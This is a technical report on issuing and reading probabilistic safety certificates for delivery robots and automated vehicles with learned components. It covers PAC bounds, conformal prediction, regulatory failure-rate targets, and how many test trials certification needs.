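# Probabilistic safety certificates for robots and autonomous vehicles that use learned models

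## What a probabilistic safety certificate says

A probabilistic safety certificate is a statement that a robot will fail with at most a given probability, together with a level of confidence in that statement. Engineers compute it from data, usually recorded or simulated runs of the robot. They use it when they cannot prove that the robot is safe in every situation, which is usually the case when machine learning has produced part of its software.

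A company might run a fleet of delivery robots that makes 1,000 trips a day, each about 15 minutes long, on city pavements full of pedestrians. That comes to 250 hours of driving a day. Each robot relies on learned models, which are components that developers fit to data, in four places. A perception network turns camera images into the positions of people, kerbs and parked bicycles. A predictor estimates where each pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. A motion model describes how the robot responds to commands, such as how far it rolls on wet paving after braking. The policy, often another neural network, uses all of this to set steering and speed. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), lists much the same places and describes the components as fragile, partly because conditions in use drift away from those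 in the training data.

### Why proof for every case is usually out of reach

Software engineers have ways of proving that a program can never do a certain thing. In model checking, a tool explores every possible execution of a simplified, discrete model of the program and either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes how neural networks have made this kind of analysis much harder. For example, a proof that the delivery robot never touches a pedestrian would need a mathematical description of every camera image with a pedestrian in it. Nobody has such a description, which is why the company trained a perception network.

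The other obstacle is size. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, point out that the number of scenarios to check grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and the robot's own models may add millions of parameters. Proofs that cover every case are still possible for small systems. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe methods that test a system on a grid of states and use a limit on how fast its behaviour can change to cover the states in between. If the system has no randomness, the result is certain. But a grid with ten values per variable has 1,000 points for three variables and a million for six, and a street scene has far more than six variables.

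Engineers can also search for failures, a practice known as falsification. This finds bugs, but a search that finds none proves little. He and colleagues therefore argue for a middle course, which is to prove that the failure rate, averaged over the scenarios the robot will meet, is below a set threshold. Such a proof doesn't guarantee safety in each scenario. It is probably the best guarantee available for a robot among pedestrians, but it is only as reliable as the match between the scenarios in the data and those on the street.

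### The failure bound and the confidence level

Call one complete trip an episode, and let every episode count as a success or a failure. Let p be the probability that the robot fails on a new trip within its operating conditions: the places, weather, traffic and tasks for which the company makes the claim. Nobody knows p. The company collects data at random and uses them to arrive at a number ε, by a procedure with the property

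P_data ( p ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, the failure probability is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. The bound ε applies to future trips, so if ε is 1%, the fleet may average up to ten failed trips a day. The δ allows for the chance that the test data are misleading. A robot that fails on 2% of its trips will occasionally finish a few hundred test trips without failing, and a bound based on those trips will be too low. If many teams ran the same procedure with δ set to 5%, each on fresh data, at most 5% of them would get a false bound in the long run.

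Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) describe "two layers of probability" in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. Guarantees of this form are commonly called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* that "probably" refers to 1 − δ and "approximately" to ε.

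In its procedure for testing a vendor's black-box policies, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the confidence level to express statistical uncertainty and the acceptable failure probability to express how much risk the deployer tolerates. More data reduce only the uncertainty. As test trips accumulate, the computed bound falls towards the true failure probability p, and lowering it further requires improving the robot.

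### Statements with a single level

Many published guarantees carry one number instead of two. They take the form

P_data and new trip ( failure ) ≤ α,

where the probability averages over the data and the new trip together. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. It is the standard product of conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to put a margin around a learned model's predictions; there α is the miscoverage level, the allowed probability that the true outcome falls outside the margin. A recent robotic example is *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026), on modular robots that split and merge. Its limit was 10% of episodes with any unsafe commitment, and in 1,050 test episodes the actual figure was 0.95%.

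A company usually calibrates only once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that an error rate that is correct on average over possible calibration sets may not be close to the advertised rate for the one set the company has. Under mild conditions the true rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets, so the company can calculate how likely it is to exceed the target by a given amount. Suppose the company calibrates its pedestrian predictor on 99 independent trips, with α at 1%. For about 37% of the calibration sets it might have drawn, the true share of trips on which a pedestrian leaves the predicted region is above 1%. For about 5% of them it is above 3%. With 9,999 calibration trips, the true share typically lies within a tenth of a percentage point or so of the target.

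A two-level certificate with a fixed ε always implies a marginal one, but with a looser bound. In the worst case, the robot fails on every trip for the fraction δ of data sets where the ε bound does not hold, so the average failure probability is at most ε + δ. If ε is 1% and δ is 5%, the marginal bound is 6%.

### "At most 1% of trips fail, with 95% confidence"

Suppose a certificate states with 95% confidence that a trip picked at random from the operating conditions succeeds with a probability of at least 99%. The 95% is the confidence that this bound is true, not the chance that the next trip will be safe.

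A subtler mistake is to read 95% as the chance that this particular certificate is true. Trained people make this mistake too. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. The chance that a certificate is true can be far below 95%. Suppose the company issues a certificate whenever a robot completes 299 test trips without a failure. A robot that fails on exactly 1% of trips would pass this test about one time in twenty. If every design the company tests actually fails on 2% of trips, each robot passes roughly once in 420 attempts. The procedure then stays well within its 5% error limit, even though every certificate it issues is false.

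Haroon and Fleming (2026) observed this in *Certified Safety Curation*. Their method certifies that a set of recorded robot runs, selected for training, contains no more than a stated share of unsafe ones. With δ set at 10%, they repeated the draw of calibration data thousands of times, and the method issued a false certificate in at most 7.8% of draws on any task. On a simulated walking task called Ant, however, it issued certificates in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of them were false. They suggest dividing δ by the estimated chance of obtaining a certificate, which bounds the error rate among the certificates issued. A manager who hears that a design passed on the ninth attempt should likewise take the eight failures into account.

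A certificate that bounds the average failure rate at 1% also doesn't guarantee that rate on every street. If 5% of trips pass one awkward crossing and the robot fails on a fifth of those, the fleet's overall failure rate is 1% even if it never fails elsewhere. When the average is at most 1%, at most a tenth of trips can take place in circumstances where the failure probability is 10% or higher, but this limit doesn't identify those circumstances. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) develops limits of this kind for conformal prediction.

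A company that wants a guarantee about new districts can treat each district as one sample. Schnitzer and colleagues sample many tasks, run the policy repeatedly in each, and bound the probability that the policy will reach a required level of performance in a new task. The fleet's certificate might then state, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of new districts will have a trip success rate of at least 99%. This claim differs from the one in the manager's certificate and requires data from many districts.

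Averages over time can be just as misleading. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) compares controllers certified to keep the risk below its limit at all decision times simultaneously with two methods that aim only for the right frequency over time. By a conservative count, those two methods exceeded the limit in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs, while the certified controllers exceeded it in none of 200.

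### What nearly all the methods assume

The data must be generated in the same way as future cases will be. Most methods require independent samples from one fixed distribution. Conformal prediction requires only that the data be exchangeable, a slightly weaker condition which means that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Authors often advertise these methods as "distribution-free" because the user need not assume a bell curve or any other particular shape. The user must still test in the conditions the robot will face.

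Making test episodes independent takes some care. GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a fresh random state before each episode so that nothing carries over. This is harder on real pavements. A thousand test trips on the same ten streets are not a thousand independent samples of the city, because the peculiarities of those streets recur across trips. Schnitzer and colleagues make a similar point about repeated runs of one task, and conclude that a guarantee for a single future episode can use only one run from each task.

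The methods also assume that the robot doesn't change. The company tests one policy with one perception network on one set of hardware, and the certificate applies only to that combination. It no longer holds after a software update or if the policy keeps learning on the job.

Finally, a certificate depends on failures being recorded correctly. If a robot hits someone's ankle and no sensor detects it, the trip is recorded as a success, and the calculation does not reveal the error. The definition of failure can also mislead. GS and colleagues note that a policy can achieve zero safety violations by ending every episode immediately, so they count an episode as failed if the robot breaks a safety limit or misses its goal.

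### A note on symbols

Papers use different notation, and the same letter can have opposite meanings. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) and *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), δ is the confidence level and should be near one, whereas in most other work it is the chance of error and should be near zero. In *Certify, Then Select* (2026), δ is the largest distance between the robot's actual position and the position given by its model. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) associates ε with the confidence level. From here on, this report uses ε for the failure bound, 1 − δ for the confidence level and α for the miscoverage level, regardless of the source's notation.

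| Work | Limit on failures or misses | Chance of a false bound | Beware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols from here on | ε; α in conformal prediction | δ | |
| Schnitzer and colleagues | ε | δ | ε counts tasks, not single runs |
| Haroon and Fleming | α | δ | α limits unsafe runs in the training data |
| Samari and colleagues | ε₁ | ε₂ | |
| Dietrich and colleagues | ε | β | δ is a data sample |
| Lindemann and colleagues | δ | β | δ is the miscoverage level |
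| *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* | ε | 1 − δ | δ is the confidence |
| *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* | ρ | 1 − δ | ρ is a share of states, not of trips |
| *Certify, Then Select* | ε | none | marginal guarantee; δ is a distance |
| *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* | a rate per hour | ε with subscript D | |

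### Which method certifies which part

Test runs certify the whole robot. The tester counts failed trips without needing to know how the robot works inside, so the approach suits black-box policies. Simulation extends it to failures too rare to observe in a feasible number of real trips, provided the simulator is accurate. Conformal prediction mostly certifies components, such as the pedestrian predictor or the perception network, by measuring how wrong they tend to be. Methods from control theory apply to the motion model. One method searches for a barrier function, a function of the robot's state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states. The way its value changes as the robot moves shows that the robot stays in the safe states.

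Other certificates cover something related to the robot's behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. The certificate for the monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits false alarms during successful runs, but not missed failures. Haroon and Fleming certify training data, and they say explicitly that a clean training set does not necessarily produce a safe policy. On one simulated swimming task, 14.5% of the runs in the selected data were unsafe, which was within the 25% limit, but the resulting policy had an average safety cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

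Extending a guarantee from one component to the whole robot requires a further argument. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* gives one for a robot that works beside a person. A wrong prediction of the person's movement is dangerous only if it leads to contact, so the method first bounds the probability of a wrong prediction. It then replays the wrong predictions at random positions around the robot to bound the probability that one of them leads to a dangerous contact. Each bound has its own confidence level, and the overall confidence is the product of the two, so two bounds at about 97.5% give 95% overall.

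## Defining the failure and setting an acceptable failure probability

A company should write down its safety claim before anyone collects test data. The claim should specify what counts as a failure, the unit of exposure (a trip, an hour, a road crossing), the operating conditions and the failure probability the company will accept. If the team decides any of this after seeing results, it can choose the definition under which the robot happened to do well, and the stated confidence level will then be too high.

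### What counts as a failure

For a robot among pedestrians, the obvious failure to count is contact with a person. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) defines safety in this setting as limiting the chance of a physical collision. Contacts are fairly easy to confirm and more common than injuries, so the company learns more from a given number of test trips. However, a shopping bag brushing against a waiting robot counts the same as a collision that breaks someone's ankle. Counting injuries instead avoids this problem, but whether a bump injures someone depends on who was hit, and the company may never hear about minor injuries such as bruises.

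The company can also count how often the robot leaves a safe region, for example by moving faster than walking pace within half a metre of a person. These departures are much more frequent than contacts, and the barrier functions of control theory need a safe region anyway. But the robot's log omits any pedestrian the cameras miss, so test trips need an independent measurement of where people were.

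Industrial robotics offers a definition of failure that falls between any contact and injury. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for these machines. For robots that work without a fence, the standard permits contact below set limits on force and pressure, and it distinguishes a clamped hand from an arm that the robot pushes aside. A delivery company could likewise count only contacts above such a limit. It would have to find its own values, because part 1 of the standard excludes robots that the public can reach (ISO, 2025), and a limit meant for factory workers may be too high for a toddler.

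Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues for counting collisions even when someone else was at fault. If another driver runs a red light and the autonomous car had time to stop but didn't, a count based on blame omits a problem that engineers could fix. Koopman also treats blocked fire engines and wrong-way driving as safety incidents even when nobody is hurt. Giving such events their own claims and bounds is better than adding them to the collisions, because a combined score would require weighting a blocked fire engine against a broken leg.

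### Operating conditions

Strawn and Sokol quote a definition of safety from the US standards agency NIST that applies only "under defined conditions". For road vehicles, these conditions are usually called the operational design domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, lists conditions that the vehicle must be able to recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, type of road and, where it applies, geographical area. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, advises treating anything missing from the manufacturer's description of the domain as outside it, in its guidance on these rules.

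Some trips start inside the conditions and end outside them. If it begins to snow halfway through a trip, the EU rules require an automated vehicle to detect this and bring itself to a safe stop. A company that drops these trips from its count leaves out some of the hardest situations its robots face. A simple remedy is to count every trip that starts inside the conditions.

An average failure rate can hide a higher rate in bad weather, just as it can hide one at an awkward crossing. If it rains on 10% of trips, a robot that fails on 0.5% of wet trips can still meet an overall limit of 0.1%. Aircraft certification is stricter. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of systems in large aircraft, applicants should usually assume that a condition the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in very poor visibility, will occur with probability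 1. By that rule, the delivery company would have to meet its 0.1% limit on wet trips alone.

A complete claim for the fleet might be that the robot touches a person, or a pram, wheelchair or bicycle with someone in or on it, on at most 1 in 1,000 trips, whoever is at fault. The claim would cover trips that leave the depot for the six central districts between 7 am and 10 pm, with no snow or ice at departure, using hardware revision C and software version 4.2.

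### From seconds to trips to years

Planning software looks only a short way ahead, so researchers often state a bound per planning window. Say the window is 10 seconds and the robot fails in a window with probability 0.001. That sounds safe. A 15-minute trip contains 90 such windows, and if they are independent, the probability of at least one failure on the trip is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁹⁰ ≈ 8.6%.

Windows on the same trip are rarely independent, because a crowded street or a dirty lens affects many in a row. Even without independence, the probability that at least one window fails is at most the sum of the windows' failure probabilities (the union bound), here 90 × 0.001 = 9%. The true figure could be as low as 0.1% if the failures are concentrated on the same few trips, but a company that knows only the bound per window can claim no better than 9%, or 90 failed trips a day. To claim 0.001 per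 trip using the union bound, it would need a bound of about 0.000011 per window.

For the whole fleet, with its 1,000 trips and 250 driving hours a day, the conversions are:

| Bound per trip | Equivalent per hour | Average for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.36 | 90 failures a day |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | one failure a day |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | one failure in ten years |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | one failure in 110 years |

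If trips are independent, a fleet that averages one failure in ten years has a 63% chance of at least one failure in that time. A company that wants a 95% chance of no failures in ten years needs a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per trip, roughly twenty times lower.

Converting a failure probability per trip to one per hour requires deciding which part of the trip is dangerous. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that accident statistics appear per flight, per departure and per flight hour, and prefers time of exposure. The FAA normally divides the probability of failure on an average flight by the length of that flight. It makes an exception for failures that matter only in one phase, such as landing. Dividing a landing risk of 3 × 10⁻⁹ by the length of a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times smaller, so the FAA has applicants divide by one hour instead, whatever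 the length of the flight.

The fleet has the same problem with road crossings. If most of the danger is at the kerb and the company adds longer routes with no extra crossings, its failure rate per hour falls even though pedestrians are no safer. A bound per crossing, or per trip with the number of crossings stated, avoids this.

### Where an acceptable probability comes from

Most discussions of acceptable risk in automated driving start with human drivers. The European Commission defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A fair comparison is hard to find. Koopman points out that a new robotaxi on good roads in mild weather should not be compared with a human average that includes drunk drivers, twenty-year-old cars and icy roads. For a pavement robot, the natural comparison is a courier on foot or on a bicycle,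 but the company will probably struggle to find out how many pedestrians couriers injure per hour of work.

A benchmark based on totals also does not account for who gets hurt. Koopman imagines that automation cuts US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all of those killed are children on marked crossings outside schools, a result few people would accept. Koopman therefore treats the human benchmark as one of several constraints. Another is that no identifiable group should face a substantially higher risk than before. For the fleet, this might mean a separate bound for contacts with children or with people who use a white cane.

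A target can also be based on the risk to the most exposed person. Suppose the city decides that the robots should not give anyone more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury per year. A street trader might pass ten robots a day, or 3,650 a year, so the chance of serious injury per encounter can be at most about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a trip involves 50 encounters, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per trip.

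The city may instead limit the total harm. If it will tolerate one serious injury in ten years from the whole fleet, the limit is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, about twenty times looser than the one derived from the street trader. This per-trip limit tightens as the business grows, falling to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ at 10,000 trips a day. The individual limit changes only if the same people meet more robots, so expanding into another city does not affect it.

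### Targets in current standards and rules

Many companies would rather adopt a figure that a regulator already uses. The best known is aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. For less severe conditions, the FAA allows about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour if they are "hazardous" and about 10⁻⁵ if they are "major".

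The 10⁻⁹ figure began as a rough estimate, according to the FAA's own history. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

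The FAA applies the 10⁻⁹ limit only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable", such as the failure of a pump or circuit that breaks at a known rate. For mistakes in design and software, it relies on development assurance, a process for finding and correcting errors that doesn't produce a failure probability. A perception network that fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing is working as its developers built it, so the limit doesn't apply to that failure. Meeting the limit is also not enough by itself, because the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is.

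The EU rules for automated vehicles come closer to what the delivery company needs, although they apply to road vehicles rather than pavement robots. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. The JRC explains that the figure comes from aggregated EU accident data and that manufacturers may use another measure, such as injuries, collisions or impact energy, if they can show that safety does not suffer. It also concedes that the data do not reflect the performance of competent and careful drivers. Under the rules, manufacturers should consider that performance where such data exist. The criterion covers learned software, since the European Commission's definition of operational safety includes missed and false detections in a vehicle with no fault. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements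 for automated valet parking and left the footnote unchanged.

Machinery standards group failure rates into bands. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e. According to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, level a means between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for level e. Industrial robots usually use level d, which covers 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, the same range as level 2 on the separate safety integrity level (SIL) scale. A dangerous failure is one that would keep a safety function from working when needed, so that, for example, the robot would not stop when someone steps through a light curtain. It injures people only if they are there at the time. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, reports that the 2023 edition of the standard replaced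 "probability" with "average frequency" in the name of the measure, with no technical change.

The earlier edition of ISO 10218 required level d and a redundant design for almost every safety function. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition, which became a harmonised standard in the EU in September 2026, sets a default for each function: level d for a protective stop, level c for an emergency stop, and usually level b for the controls of very weak robots. Designers may depart from these defaults if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* adds that a redundant design is no longer compulsory if the failure rate is low enough. The threshold is 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which the committee agreed on after years of debate, according to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, written by a committee member. The same article describes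 systematic failures, which come from design mistakes, as a greater concern in complex technology than the random hardware faults that the failure rates count.

Cars have a similar standard, ISO 26262. Part 5 (ISO, 2018) requires manufacturers to calculate the rate at which random hardware faults violate a safety goal. Engineers usually aim for a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for the most demanding class, ASIL D, and below 10⁻⁷ per hour for the next one, ASIL C. According to BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level*, the standard does not address nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. A learned pedestrian detector could run on hardware that meets ASIL D and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred.

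For drones, the acceptable failure probability depends on whether anyone is on board. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to apply a limit of 10⁻⁹ per failure condition to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. For uncrewed drones, SORA, the risk method that European operators use for more demanding flights, is based on a target of about one death on the ground per million flight hours. This target covers loss of control from any cause, including software.

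| Field | Figure per hour | What it counts | Does it cover how learned software behaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aircraft (FAA) | about 10⁻⁹ for each condition | catastrophic system failures | no |
| Automated road vehicles (European Commission) | 10⁻⁷, indicative | deaths | yes |
| Industrial robots, level d or SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | dangerous failures of a safety function | no |
| Car hardware, ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | hardware faults that defeat a safety goal | no |
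| Uncrewed drones (SORA) | about 10⁻⁶ | deaths on the ground | yes, with all other causes |

None of these figures has a confidence level. The FAA asks applicants to allow for uncertainty "in a conservative way" and accepts a calculated value up to three times the 10⁻⁹ target. The European Commission requires manufacturers to describe the uncertainty of their results but doesn't say how certain the results must be. A company that adopts one of these rates as its failure bound therefore still has to choose δ. Published certificates for robots that use learned models have far looser bounds than these rates.

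### Dividing a target among components

Different teams usually build the perception network, the predictor and the motion model, and each needs its own target. The safe way to divide the total is the union bound again. If every failed trip involves a failure of at least one component on a list, then

p_system ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k,

whether or not the components fail independently. Suppose the fleet's limit is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ serious contacts per trip. The company might allow 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for perception, 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ for the pedestrian predictor, 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ for the motion model, 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ for brakes, wheels and batteries. Equal shares are simpler, but it makes sense to give more to the component that is hardest to improve. The list has to be complete. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions instead of the assumed hundred, each could meet its 10⁻⁹ and the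 total would still be three times too high.

All the shares must also be in the same unit, which can make them very small. At ten images a second, a trip produces 9,000 images, so perception's share is less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per image, which is too small to test. It is better to define perception's failure as missing someone in the robot's path for a full second, because a network that misses a pedestrian in one image will usually detect them in the next.

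The JRC warns that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, since the cases that matter tend to occur in rare conditions. Adding the risks is sound as long as each term is a valid upper bound, but an estimate from ordinary driving that contains none of the rare cases does not provide such a bound.

Redundant components can each have a much looser failure target, but only if they fail independently. In an example from the FAA, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second fault occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If only the combination is catastrophic, the catastrophic failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Similarly, if a delivery robot's camera system and laser scanner each miss a pedestrian on 1 trip in 1,000, and they fail independently, both miss on 1 trip in a million.

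Fog could make this calculation wrong. Suppose there is fog on 1% of trips, and each sensor misses a pedestrian on 10% of foggy trips but never in clear air. Each sensor still misses on 1 trip in 1,000 overall. But both miss on 1 trip in 10,000, a hundred times the rate found by multiplying their overall miss rates, even though they fail independently of each other in fog. If the company doesn't know how the failures are related, it can claim only 1 in 1,000 for the pair, the same as for one sensor alone.

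The JRC therefore accepts splitting a target by multiplication only if the system's architecture establishes a degree of statistical independence and harm occurs only when all the individual shortcomings occur together. The FAA goes further and treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Independence will often be hard to show for learned components. Two networks trained on the same recordings are likely to make errors on the same pedestrians, and a predictor that takes its input from a perception network inherits that network's errors.

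The designer must also divide the allowed chance of a false bound among the components. By the same worst-case sum, five component certificates, each at 99% confidence, give at least 95% confidence for the whole robot.

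## Certifying a finished robot from test runs

Testing the whole robot avoids dividing the target among the robot's components. The company runs the robot on N trips within its operating conditions and counts the failures.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose every test trip succeeds. If the trips are independent and the robot fails on each with probability p, it finishes all N without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. For a robot with p above ε, that is less than (1 − ε)^N. The company therefore chooses N so that

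(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ.

A robot with p > ε then has at most a δ chance of a clean test, so after a clean test the company can claim p ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for N gives N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), which is close to ln(1/δ)/ε when ε is small. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so N clean trips give an upper bound on p of roughly 3/N.

A 1% bound at 95% confidence takes 299 clean trips. A 0.1% bound takes 2,995, or three days of the fleet's operation. The target of one serious contact in ten years, 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per trip, would take about 11 million clean trips. At 1,000 trips a day that is 30 years, and every software update would restart the count. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer trips than lowering the bound. A 1% bound at 99% confidence takes 459 clean trips.

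The rule often rejects robots that meet the bound. A robot that fails on 0.5% of trips has half the failure rate that a 1% bound allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trips without a failure. Even a robot that fails on 0.1% of trips misses the certificate about one time in four.

### Allowing some failures

A longer test can tolerate a few failures. The usual bound for this case is the one that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of the N trips fail, the bound is the largest failure probability q at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ:

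ε = max { q : P( Binomial(N, q) ≤ k ) ≥ δ }.

With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule. Suppose the robot fails on 3 of 1,000 test trips, an observed rate of 0.3%. If its true rate were 0.77%, the company would expect 7.7 failures and would see three or fewer about 5% of the time. Higher rates make that result even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 0.77%.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show that if a test accepts a robot only when this bound is below the limit, the probability of accepting an unsafe robot is at most δ. They checked the bound on a simulated walking robot, using 1,000 batches of 100 runs with δ set to 20%, and it held in at least the guaranteed 80% of batches.

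The next table shows how many trips a test needs for a given number of failures. The middle column comes from GS and colleagues, and the same formula gives the last column.

| Failures in the test | Trips for a 5% bound at 90% confidence | Trips for a 1% bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |
| 10 | 306 | 1,693 |

If a company plans 1,693 trips and allows up to ten failures, the robot with a 0.5% failure rate has a 77% chance of passing, instead of 22%.

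### What a small test can show

Robotics researchers rarely run hundreds of trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of hardware trials at 20 to 30. If a robot succeeds in all of 20 trials, the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its success rate still extends down to 83.2%. A robot that fails one trial in six on average would succeed in all 20 about one time in forty. The one-sided 95% lower limit is slightly higher, at 86.1%, because it allows a 5% chance of exceeding the true success rate, rather than 2.5%.

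Approximate formulas can make small tests look better than they are. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the normal approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%. GS and colleagues reject it for safety work because it is unreliable for probabilities near 0 and 1. The Wilson interval is a better approximation, but it does not guarantee its stated confidence level in every case. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses it for batches of ten trials, where ten successes give a lower limit of 72%, compared with 69% with Clopper–Pearson.

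Margins of error are even wider when the success rate is near 50%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs ten episodes per task, which gives a margin of about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task, which cuts the margin to about ten points. That may be precise enough to choose which of two designs to develop further, but it is far too imprecise to certify a robot that works among pedestrians.

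### Stopping when the result looks good

Each row in the table of test sizes limits false certificates to 5% only if the company chooses that row before testing. Suppose instead that the company plans 299 trips but extends the test to 473 after one failure, to 628 after a second and to 773 after a third, and issues the certificate as soon as the results match a row. The robot then has four chances to pass, and one that fails on slightly more than 1% of trips gets its certificate about 11% of the time.

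Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, 2024) advise evaluators to write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first run. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This is statistically valid if the company fixes the final number of episodes, N, in advance and stops early only to abandon hopeless tests, but not if it recomputes the bound after each batch and stops at the first pass.

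One fix is to divide δ among the planned looks at the data. With four looks, each gets 1.25%, and the company needs 437 trips without a failure, instead of 299, before it can stop.

Sequential tests remove the need to plan the looks at all. Many of them work like a bet against the claim that the robot is unsafe. For a 1% bound, start with a score of 1. Multiply it by 0.998/0.99, about 1.008, after each successful trip, and by 0.2 after each failure. If the robot fails on exactly 1% of trips, the average multiplier is

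0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

and if the robot is worse, the average is below 1. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a score ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The company can therefore check the score after every trip and issue a 95% certificate the moment it reaches 20, however long that takes.

This freedom lengthens a run with no failures from 299 trips to 373, and each failure adds about 200 more. The multipliers are based on a guess that the robot fails on 0.2% of trips. A bad guess makes the test longer but does not invalidate it.

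Running such a test for every possible bound at once produces a confidence sequence, a series of bounds over time that, with the stated confidence, all hold simultaneously. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends reporting a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary interval whenever a test stops early. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for the average performance of a single robot policy and uses simulated runs to tighten them.

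### Sequential comparison of two policies

Much recent work on sequential testing in robotics compares policies, as the company would before replacing version 4.2 of its software with 4.3. Fixed-size comparisons need many trials. Telling a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 per policy, according to Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) in *Physical AI*.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a sequential test called STEP for this purpose. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable probability of wrongly declaring the new policy better. STEP spreads this probability evenly over the trials. For each number of trials, an optimisation program finds the pairs of success counts that justify stopping. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the probability of a false verdict, when the policies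 are equally good, within the total allotted to the trials so far. The program runs before testing, so during testing the evaluator only has to look up the current counts.

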